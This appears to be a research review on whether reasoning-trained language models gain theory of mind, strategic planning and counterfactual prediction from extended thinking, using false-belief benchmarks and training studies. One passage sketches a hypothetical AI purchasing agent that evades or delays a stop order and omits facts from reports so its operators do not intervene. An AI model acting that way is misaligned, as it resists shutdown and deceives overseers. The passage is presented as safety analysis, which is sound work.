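# Whether reasoning-trained models gain theory of mind and strategic foresight from extended thinking

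## What is being asked, and how it is measured

Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Since late 2024, they have brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where they can try an approach, check it and start again. It is much less clear whether the same training, and the extra thinking before each answer, help a model work out what somebody believes or wants, plan several moves ahead when others will respond, and predict what people would do if their circumstances changed. This matters for AI safety because a system that did all of this well could foresee that its overseers were about to correct it, and act before they did.

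### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in an article on chimpanzees. They called the ability a theory because mental states are not directly observable and because inferring them makes it possible to make predictions.

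The classic test is the false-belief task, in which a character misses a change and the right answer follows the character's outdated belief rather than the facts. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains why the belief has to be false. If a hungry man is looking for food and there is chocolate in a basket, an onlooker who knows where the chocolate is can predict that he will search the basket without considering what he believes. The prediction shows whether the onlooker used the man's belief or the facts only when the two differ.

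In one such story, Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. While he is away, his sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. When Murat comes back for his chocolate, where will he look? He did not see Ayla move it, so he still believes it is in the drawer and will look there. This is a first-order question because it concerns one person's belief about the world. Most three-year-olds name the toy box, where the chocolate really is. Children start to answer correctly at around four.

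The story comes from *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017), which also uses a longer version. In the longer version, Murat passes the window and sees Ayla move the chocolate, but Ayla does not notice him. Later, while both children are out of the room, their mother finds the chocolate and moves it to the TV stand. The question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look.

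This is a second-order question, a belief about a belief, and each further "thinks that" would add one more order. The solver works from the outer belief, Ayla's, to the inner one, Murat's. Only what Ayla witnessed counts, because the question is about what she thinks Murat believes. She knows that the chocolate was in the drawer when Murat left. She did not see him at the window, so as far as she knows he missed the switch. She therefore thinks he still believes the chocolate is in the drawer, so the answer is the drawer.

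| Question | Order | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chocolate? | Zero | TV stand |
| Where will Murat look? | First | Toy box |
| Where does Ayla think Murat will look? | Second | Drawer |

Without the mother's visit, the toy box would be both the true location and the place where Murat would look, so a wrong answer wouldn't show how the child went wrong. With the visit, each order of reasoning leads to a different place. Arslan and colleagues tested 72 children aged five and six this way, and only 17% of the answers were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% fitted first-order reasoning and 29% gave the true location, so most of the children who failed had thought about Murat's mind but used one order of reasoning too few. Questions can be difficult for reasons other than order, and some researchers also count a question's effective order, the number of distinct story events needed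 to settle its successive layers.

A false-belief question also requires abilities that have little to do with understanding minds. The child has to follow a plot, remember two locations, and understand that "where will she look" does not mean "where should she look". In a variant that Bloom and German cite, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this too, though it involves no beliefs. Bloom and German concluded that passing the false-belief task is informative, but failing it is not necessarily so.

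The second half of that conclusion is much less certain for language models, because a model's training data may include the test and many discussions of it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check that Ullman devised in 2023. In the usual story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. In many such examples, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, passed the original version and failed the altered one. It had relied on a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

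### How a reasoning model is made

Users could get ordinary language models to produce a chain of thought by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Reasoning models learn to produce one during training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the usual training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's final answer and gives a fixed reward (10 in *Tülu 3*) if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

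*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its own reasoning models, gives the procedure in detail. For each training question the model writes 16 separate responses, each with its own chain of thought and answer. A program scores them. Every response then receives an "advantage",

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is that response's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and four of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. The update makes the text of the correct responses more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, nothing stands out from the group and the question teaches the model nothing.

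This scheme doesn't grade the reasoning itself, except to require that the model put it in a marked block. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained purely this way, still improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and its responses grew steadily longer during training.

The rewards usually come from mathematics, code and logic because an automatic checker needs questions with definite answers. Lambert and colleagues used roughly 30,000 training prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions that a program can check the model followed. DeepSeek also rewarded general conversation when training the full R1 model, using a model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Neither mixture targets questions about what one person thinks another believes.

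So if such a model does better on those questions, something it learned from mathematics and programming, perhaps only a habit of rechecking, has transferred to questions about people. Such transfer is possible but not guaranteed. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, this stage of training raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the average over all the benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and the score on a broad knowledge test fell by half a point.

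### Inferring, planning and imagining otherwise

The chocolate questions test the ability to infer a mental state. Planning through other agents' responses is a different skill, in which the planner has to choose an action by working out what it will lead others to believe or do. Arslan and colleagues describe a boy who secretly eats chocolates that his mother has forbidden him. When she comes back into the room, he announces that he does not like chocolate with nuts. He acted on a goal without considering what his mother would conclude from the remark. Using a causal model of someone's mind to change what they believe or do is called planning theory of mind. It becomes strategic foresight when the plan has to look several responses ahead. In games, researchers often grade the depth of this foresight by level-k reasoning, in which a player at each level best-responds to players one level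 down.

Counterfactual prediction means predicting what someone would do if their knowledge, incentives or situation were different, such as where Murat would have looked if he had not passed the window. The difficulty is setting aside what actually happened, which children can fail to do even when the question doesn't involve anyone's mind. Bloom and German cite an experiment in which younger children did badly when asked where an object would be if some event had not taken place.

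These skills do not always occur together. In another study that Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf. When they later asked a parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and point to its place if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Children of that age fail false-belief questions, yet these children adjusted their requests to what the parent knew. A language model could well do the reverse and answer every belief question correctly but negotiate badly, so high scores on those questions do not show whether it can plan.

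All three skills matter when a model might act to protect its goals from human interference. For example, an AI agent might handle a company's purchasing and pursue some aim its operators would reject. If an operator orders it to stop, the agent can tell from the order what the operator intends, and only needs a way to ignore, delay or evade it. A sophisticated evasion might involve a lie, but a crude one takes very little insight into anyone's mind. Preventing interference before anyone has given an order is harder. The agent has to infer what its operators believe about it and what they want, and make a counterfactual prediction about what they would do if they learned something they don't know. Then it has to choose an action, perhaps leaving something out of a routine report, that gives them no reason to step in and does not itself look suspicious. A mistake at any step can spoil the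 attempt. Evidence that a model resists shutdown after being ordered to stop is therefore weak evidence that it could have prevented the order.

### Isolating the effect of thinking

The cleanest comparison tests the same model with thinking turned on and off. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, allows this. Turning thinking off places an empty thinking block at the start of the model's reply, and the model then goes straight to its answer (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). Both modes use the same weights, so neither model size nor training data can explain a difference between them.

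A model with thinking off may still reason in its visible answer, a problem called leakage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found that Qwen3-8B with thinking off wrote 4,062 tokens (word fragments) per AIME problem, against 1,729 for an ordinary model of similar size, and that its answers were scattered with words like "wait". The ordinary model was from an older generation, so they also trained two models from the same base. The one trained on a mixture of thinking and direct answers scored 77% on a set of mathematics problems with thinking off, using nearly 3,000 tokens on average, while the one trained only on direct answers scored 53%, using 430. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off mode as "a softened form of thinking".

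A small difference in scores with thinking on and off can mean that thinking adds little, or that the model kept reasoning in its visible answer when thinking was off. The length of the visible answers can help distinguish these cases. It is also important to check that both conditions use the same weights. Some later Qwen3 releases have no switch for turning thinking on or off, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model but were trained differently afterward.

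**Thinking budgets.** Researchers can also run one model at several thinking budgets, which are limits or settings that control how much it reasons before it answers. If thinking helps, scores should rise with the budget, at least up to a point. But a hard limit cuts the model off before it finishes reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that the ability to answer from incomplete thinking emerged without explicit training. A poor score at a low budget may partly reflect the interruption, not just the shorter reasoning.

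High settings have a similar problem. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) altered a small model's internal activations to make it reason more. Accuracy fell by four points at the strongest setting, where more of its responses hit the length limit. Observing how long a model thinks without intervention gives even weaker evidence, because hard questions tend to produce both long chains of thought and wrong answers.

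Comparing prompted chain of thought with a direct answer works on models that have had no reasoning training, so it shows what written steps do on their own. But the two prompts usually also produce answers in different formats, and a grading program can miss a correct answer in a format it doesn't expect. Lambert and colleagues found that a more flexible way of locating the final answer sometimes raised reported mathematics scores by up to 10 points, a difference that could easily be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

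**Reinforcement learning versus supervised fine-tuning.** Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for answers it generates itself. Training separate copies of the same model with each method should show what the reward adds, although either method may just make the model think more.

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with thinking off. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its responses also grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Amplifying the weight changes from training raised accuracy to 72%, but never past the 74% that the original model reached with thinking on. Restoring the original values of the small part of the model's activations that separates thinking mode from non-thinking mode removed three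 quarters of the gain, so the training had mostly brought back an ability the model already had.

Liu and Honavar estimated that this dependence accounts for 42% to 79% of the gain across nine trained versions of three models. They found that, at equal accuracy, fine-tuning had moved the Qwen models more than twice as far towards their thinking mode as reinforcement learning had. Ranking the two methods by their scores with thinking off may therefore partly measure how much thinking each method restores. These figures come from competition mathematics, and belief questions with one-word answers may leave less room for leakage.

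The gain from training also depends on the starting model. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which even random rewards recovered most of the gain on Qwen models, so a higher score after training does not prove that the model learned anything from the content of the reward. To test whether training also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

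Comparing a new reasoning model with an older ordinary one doesn't isolate the effect of thinking first, because the two also differ in size, training data, fine-tuning and how much they have read about false-belief tasks. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested current models on first- and second-order versions of the Sally–Anne story, a false-belief task much like Murat's. Anthropic's Claude got a perfect score on both versions, with thinking on or off, well above what language models had managed in 2023. Someone who saw only the 2023 results and the score with thinking on could have credited thinking with the whole improvement. The tie doesn't prove that thinking is useless, because a perfect score leaves no room to do better, and some of the models' reasoning identified the story as a classic false-belief test.

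## Three views of what extended thinking adds

Researchers disagree about what extended thinking contributes to social reasoning. On the ability view, thinking lets a model solve problems it otherwise could not. On the reliability view, reasoning training makes a model better at using abilities it already had. On the non-transfer view, habits a model learns from mathematics do not help it answer questions about people and can make its answers worse.

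### The ability view

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it must answer a nested-belief question in one word, it has to work out every level of belief within that amount. Writing out its reasoning removes this limit, because the model can work out one level, write it down and use it to work out the next.

To work out where Ayla thinks Murat will look for his chocolate, a model can list the events and who saw each one, narrow the list to what Ayla knows, and then narrow it again to what she would expect Murat to know. The remaining events give the drawer as the answer. Each further "thinks that" requires another pass that builds on the previous one. Reasoning models sometimes do this without being told to. In a trace that de Haan and colleagues reprint, Claude noted that one character had been at a rehearsal and so probably had not heard some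 news.

Some researchers go further and propose that reasoning models simulate several minds at once. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of Chicago, argues that a reasoning trace (the text a model writes while thinking) often resembles a debate between people with different personalities and expertise. The paper attributes much of reasoning models' advantage to this debate.

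To detect it, they gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each trace and counted four behaviors: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them. DeepSeek-R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than those of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of viewpoint, when compared on the same problem and adjusted for length. The ordinary models rarely showed any of the four behaviors, regardless of size, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

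Gemini also divided each trace into separate voices. Kim and colleagues tested this ability on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a 0.86 correlation with the true number, and it assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. So Gemini can separate speakers when there are several. This doesn't show that a trace contains several voices, because one person thinking aloud also asks questions, objects and changes course.

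The interventions tested whether the conversational style affects accuracy. The researchers took a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature was active on words like "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Steering the feature in the opposite direction suppressed the conversational behaviors but lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the model's normal play seems to have depended little on them. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per problem, which may explain part of the gain.

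Kim and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown by reinforcement learning, rewarding only right answers and the correct format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicting viewpoints became more common although nothing rewarded them. In another experiment, they fine-tuned copies of the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, using dialogues for one copy and monologues for another. After 40 training steps, the dialogue copy reached 38% accuracy and the monologue copy 28%. With a Llama model of the same size, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. But the Qwen model without this fine-tuning eventually caught up with the dialogue copy, so for Qwen the dialogues sped up learning without raising the accuracy it eventually reached.

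This is fairly good evidence that questioning and objecting help a model search for an arithmetic solution, but much weaker evidence about theory of mind. The interventions used arithmetic and the detection of false political headlines, and a "perspective" in these traces may be another way to attempt a sum. The simulated voices also share all their information, whereas to predict Murat, a model has to reason from his point of view without using facts he lacks. A model could be good at arguing with itself and still be bad at reasoning from his point of view.

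### Whether the written steps cause the answer

The ability view assumes that a model uses what it writes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes experiments that cast doubt on this. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. In a 2025 study of leading open models, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of thinking steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

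The dots result is the hardest to reconcile with the ability view. A row of dots can't record who saw what, so if it helps, the benefit must come from the extra computation the model does while producing it. Dots might still fail on nested beliefs, where each pass depends on the result of the last. The Northeastern and Berkeley result is less of a problem, because 40% to 70% of the steps still had more than a minimal effect, and people's rough work also includes steps that contribute little.

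Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", in which the text they write makes it easier to produce something similar to the worked examples in their training data, much as muttering related words can jog a person's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says the company's models reason as a human would. He cites the model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. He dismisses an earlier critical study by Apple as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that the newest commercial models may not share the failures of small open ones.

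The steering experiment by Kim and colleagues can't show whether the reasoning text itself affects the answer, because strengthening a feature also changes the model's internal computation. A more direct test would be to edit one line of a trace, for example from "Ayla did not see Murat at the window" to "Ayla saw Murat at the window", and check whether the answer changes from the drawer to the toy box.

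Comparing a model's performance with thinking on and off measures whether thinking helps, whatever the mechanism, so the comparison doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. The dispute matters more to anyone who hopes to learn a model's plans by reading its trace.

### The reliability view

The main argument for the reliability view rests on the pass@k measure. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 10% of its tries. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.9^50 = 0.995. In general, if p is the chance of success on one try,

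pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If training raises a model's chance of answering correctly in one try from 10% to 80%, its score on an ordinary test rises eightfold. But even before training, the model had a 99.5% chance of finding the answer at least once in 50 tries, so training may only have made it more likely to find that answer on the first try.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single try than the base models they started from, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. In another experiment, accuracy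 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They also found that the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many tries each had.

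*OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, offers some further support. It reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one kind of pattern problem from 6% to 22%, but that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem needed a new strategy. De Haan and colleagues extend the argument to theory of mind, where they attribute the advantage of reasoning models to robustness, meaning that the models are less often misled by changes in wording.

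### Replies to the pass@k argument

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to the pass@k measure itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they argue that it gives a base model credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. They counted a try as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. This conflicts with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, which were more careful but covered only a few dozen problems.

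Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that a valid chain of thought ends in the right answer, β the same chance for a flawed chain, and q the share of chains that are valid. Under the advantage formula that DeepSeek used, and with a large enough group of responses, the average advantages are

valid chains: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ
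flawed chains: −q(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training makes valid reasoning more common. If q is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, valid chains get +0.97 on average and flawed ones −0.24. But if a shortcut raises β to 0.85, the figure for valid chains drops to +0.12. Belief questions are vulnerable to this, because a model that guesses between two containers is right half the time.

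Others accept the measure but dispute what the decline means. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to repeated training on problems the model can already solve. A problem solved in one of eight training attempts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, which puts its pass@256 at practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's answers on a few solutions. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised single-try accuracy on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

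During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gain from choosing training problems near the limit of what the model can solve, whereas ordinary training left pass@256 slightly below the base model's on average.

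So reinforcement learning need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The evidence that it widens that range is weaker. The full method that Chen and colleagues propose raised pass@256 by 10 points on the 2025 AIME, but by 0.4 points or less on three other benchmarks. A model that fails 256 times may also still be able to solve the problem. With a one in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

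The answer may also depend on the task. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first had to find the director's name. With 64 tries at each question, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A copy fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training questions solved 73. The reinforcement-learning model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could be chance. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger, since nine questions were solved only by the reinforcement-learning model and one only by the fine-tuned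 model.

Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that multi-turn interaction might take a model beyond what its base model can do. If so, the reliability view could be right about single belief questions but wrong about planning, where each move depends on how someone responded to the last. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that training on Countdown also let a model handle longer problems and forms of solution it had not met in training, which pass@k alone would not reveal. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position, in which training sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behavior near the limits of its ability.

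The pass@k argument is limited in two ways as evidence about theory of mind. When a question has two possible locations, blind guessing gives at least one right answer in ten tries 99.9% of the time, so the measure is almost useless for such questions unless someone also grades the reasoning. The argument also compares models before and after training rather than answers with and without thinking, and base models write out reasoning too. Nested beliefs could therefore require written steps, as the ability view holds, even if training only makes a model take those steps more consistently.

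Greater reliability can also matter as much as a new ability. If each step of a ten-step plan succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan works 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it works 90% of the time. An agent that tried to deceive its overseers might get only one attempt, so a method that works once in 50 attempts would be of little use to it.

### The non-transfer view

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* argues that theory of mind is "weakly verifiable". In the number game Countdown, a model can check each attempt against the target, so it loses little by trying many. Social questions often have no such check. If a colleague says "go ahead without me", they may be busy, generous or hurt, and no calculation can show which. As the model deliberates longer, it produces more alternatives, and it may lose track of the character's perspective and replace a correct first interpretation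 with a wrong one.

A simple calculation shows when reconsidering helps. Suppose a model's first reading is right 80% of the time. When it reconsiders, it abandons a right reading with probability a and repairs a wrong one with probability b. Its accuracy becomes

0.8(1 − a) + 0.2b,

which is an improvement only if b is more than four times a. In arithmetic this is easy to achieve, because checking exposes wrong answers and confirms right ones. If the model has nothing to check against and both probabilities are 0.2, one round of reconsidering lowers its accuracy to 68%, and further rounds bring it closer to 50%. The better the first reading was, the more there is to lose.

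This is a good argument for the non-transfer view over the other two. If thinking supplied missing steps, or training made existing skills more reliable, more thinking should rarely hurt. Yet the same study found that raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 lowered its score on deeply nested belief questions. Some evidence also suggests that training in one area need not help in another. The model Zhai and colleagues used could solve 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after its search training.

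The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the evidence very well, though. Answers to nested-belief questions are among the easiest to verify in social reasoning, because the story specifies who was in the room. If thinking did harm because answers were hard to verify, it should do the most harm on questions about emotions and intentions. But reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on the study's broadest benchmark, which includes such questions, and worse on some of the nested-belief puzzles. A defender of the ability view could reply that those models took the right kind of steps but too many of them. The study found some support for this, since a short prompted chain of thought helped ordinary models. It also concluded that reasoning models have the relevant abilities but use them badly, which is close to the reliability view.

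### What each view predicts

The three views propose mechanisms that imply different results on five disputed points, including what happens when researchers switch thinking on and off in the same model. A gain on the first try with thinking on would fit both the ability view and the reliability view. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to give the model many tries with thinking off and see whether it ever produces a correct answer for valid reasons.

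Certified nested beliefs provide a harder test, with questions built to guarantee that a model can reach the answer only by working through the layers of belief. The ability view predicts that the advantage of thinking on these questions grows with each layer that needs another step. Transfer after training concerns whether practice on mathematics, or on one type of belief question, improves performance on other social questions.

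The dispute also covers planning around other people's thinking and predicting real people, where the text doesn't contain the answer. A model that is planning can sometimes check its view of another person by acting and seeing how they respond, which weakens the argument from poor verifiability. It usually gets no such feedback before it has to answer a question about what real people will do.

| Disputed point | Ability view | Reliability view | Non-transfer view |
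|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on or off | Thinking solves questions that many tries without it do not | Thinking helps on the first try, but many tries without it close the gap | Little gain, and losses when thinking runs long |
| Certified nested beliefs | The advantage of thinking grows with depth | Fewer slips, but about the same maximum depth | Long thinking fails more often as depth grows |
| Transfer after training | Learned steps carry over to new and deeper questions | Gains where the base model sometimes succeeds already | Mathematics training helps little; social tasks need their own |
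| Planning through other minds | More thinking allows plans that look further ahead | Steadier use of strategies already within reach | Little gain unless training includes other agents |
| Prediction of real people | Better predictions, especially when circumstances change | More consistent predictions with the same blind spots | No gain, or a worse answer than the first reading |

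## Thinking switched on and off on standard belief questions

Two studies from early 2026 compared models with and without extended thinking on standard theory-of-mind tests and drew nearly opposite conclusions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that reasoning models often did no better than ordinary ones, and that long thinking seemed to make them do worse. De Haan and colleagues found that thinking made a model steadier. The results conflict less than the conclusions do, because some of the apparent harm may come from a limit on how much the models could write.

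### Five pairings on three benchmarks

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compares five reasoning models with four ordinary ones in five pairs. Only the Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B pairs use the same weights, with thinking switched on or off. DeepSeek-R1 is paired with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are each paired with GPT-4o, a different model.

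All three benchmarks are multiple choice. ToMBench has questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge in short stories. ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing language models. In one, Liam presses his friend Ethan to admit that something is wrong, and the question is how Liam feels while doing so. The options include frustration, anxiety and relief, and more than one is plausible.

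HiToM has the highest-order questions, ranging from order zero to order four. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), its characters may also lie to each other, in public or in private, and each question has 15 options, so a blind guess is right about 6.7% of the time. In one story, five people are in a bathroom with a green pepper in a blue suitcase. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves, and then Jacob leaves. Lily moves it to a green pantry and leaves. Then Lucas leaves, and Alexander puts the pepper back in the suitcase.

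A third-order question about this story might be "Where does Lucas think Lily thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is?" Jacob last saw it in the blue bottle, and Lily and Lucas both watched him leave before it moved again, so the answer is the blue bottle. A model that ignored Lucas and Lily and considered only where Jacob thinks the pepper is would also be right. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), which audited HiToM's questions, set out to remove this weakness.

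| Accuracy (%), ordinary / thinking | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 60.7 / 54.7 | 82.2 / 79.2 | 79.7 / 80.3 |
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B off / on | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B off / on | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |

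The thinking side of each pairing scored higher on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO, though o3 was only half a point behind on ToMATO. On HiToM, the thinking side scored lower in three pairings and higher in two, with much larger margins in both directions. The averages hide differences between question types. On ToMBench, for example, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score on belief questions from 65.6% to 83.3% but lowered its score on questions about knowledge from 55.5% to 47.9%.

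HiToM shows a clear pattern once its questions are separated by order. The next table gives the thinking model's lead in percentage points.

| Thinking model's lead on HiToM | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini over GPT-4o | +2 | +4 | −11 | −12 | −13 |
| o3 over GPT-4o | +2 | +22 | +16 | +22 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | +1 | +11 | −9 | −34 | −41 |
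| Qwen3-8B, on over off | +0.4 | +1 | −11 | −13 | −16 |
| Qwen3-32B, on over off | +3 | +15 | +5 | +20 | +4 |

On factual and first-order belief questions, the thinking model scored higher in all five pairings. Starting at second order, some thinking models scored lower than their counterparts, but o3 and Qwen3-32B did not. DeepSeek-V3 is an odd baseline for R1 because it answered 60.8% of fourth-order questions correctly, almost as many as first-order ones (65.0%). A model that worked through every layer of belief should make more mistakes as layers are added, so V3 may have used a shortcut on some of these questions, and R1's 41-point deficit may overstate how much thinking reduced its accuracy.

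The study also argues that thinking and direct answers have complementary strengths. Of HiToM's 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B solved 107 with thinking and 97 without, but only 58 were solved both ways. If each mode's right answers had fallen at random among the questions, about 43 would have overlapped, so 58 is not a large overlap for a consistent ability. Two runs of the same mode with some randomness might disagree nearly as much, and comparing such runs would show whether the modes are really good at different questions.

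### Longer thinking, lower scores

The researchers attribute the losses to what they call slow thinking collapse, in which prolonged deliberation on complex questions leads the model away from the right answer. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, mostly on higher-order questions. Because hard questions produce both long reasoning and mistakes, the researchers also controlled how much the models thought.

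Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered its HiToM score from 83.8% to 69.3% but barely changed its scores on ToMATO and ToMBench. The Qwen3 models were also tested with a fixed limit on thinking tokens, after which they had to answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1% with ordinary thinking and 55.8% with thinking off.

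They then built an intervention called Slow-to-Fast. The word "wait" usually starts another round of checking, so when a model is about to write it for the third time, the program inserts a sentence that ends the thinking and prompts an answer. On HiToM, this raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs from 57.1% to 70.1%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 68.0% to 68.2%. Qwen3-8B rose to 55.7% on HiToM and 70.0% on ToMATO, almost exactly its scores with thinking off, so the intervention removed the harm from thinking but added no benefit. On ToMBench, it had no effect on most models' scores and lowered one by three points.

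A modest amount of reasoning did help. Chain-of-thought prompting raised DeepSeek-V3's HiToM score from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B's score with thinking off from 52.5% to 64.7%. The starting scores are three and six points lower, respectively, than the same models' scores in the main comparison, which suggests how much results can vary with the prompt or the run. The study also reprints a HiToM prompt that asks for step-by-step analysis before the answer. If the ordinary models received that prompt in the main comparison, they were not really answering directly either.

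### The output limit

The researchers capped every model's output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. That is plenty for an ordinary model, but a reasoning model may use it all before reaching its answer. A token is about four characters of English text, so the cap falls between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, the range where R1's errors are concentrated. Some of those errors may therefore be responses that hit the limit before giving an answer.

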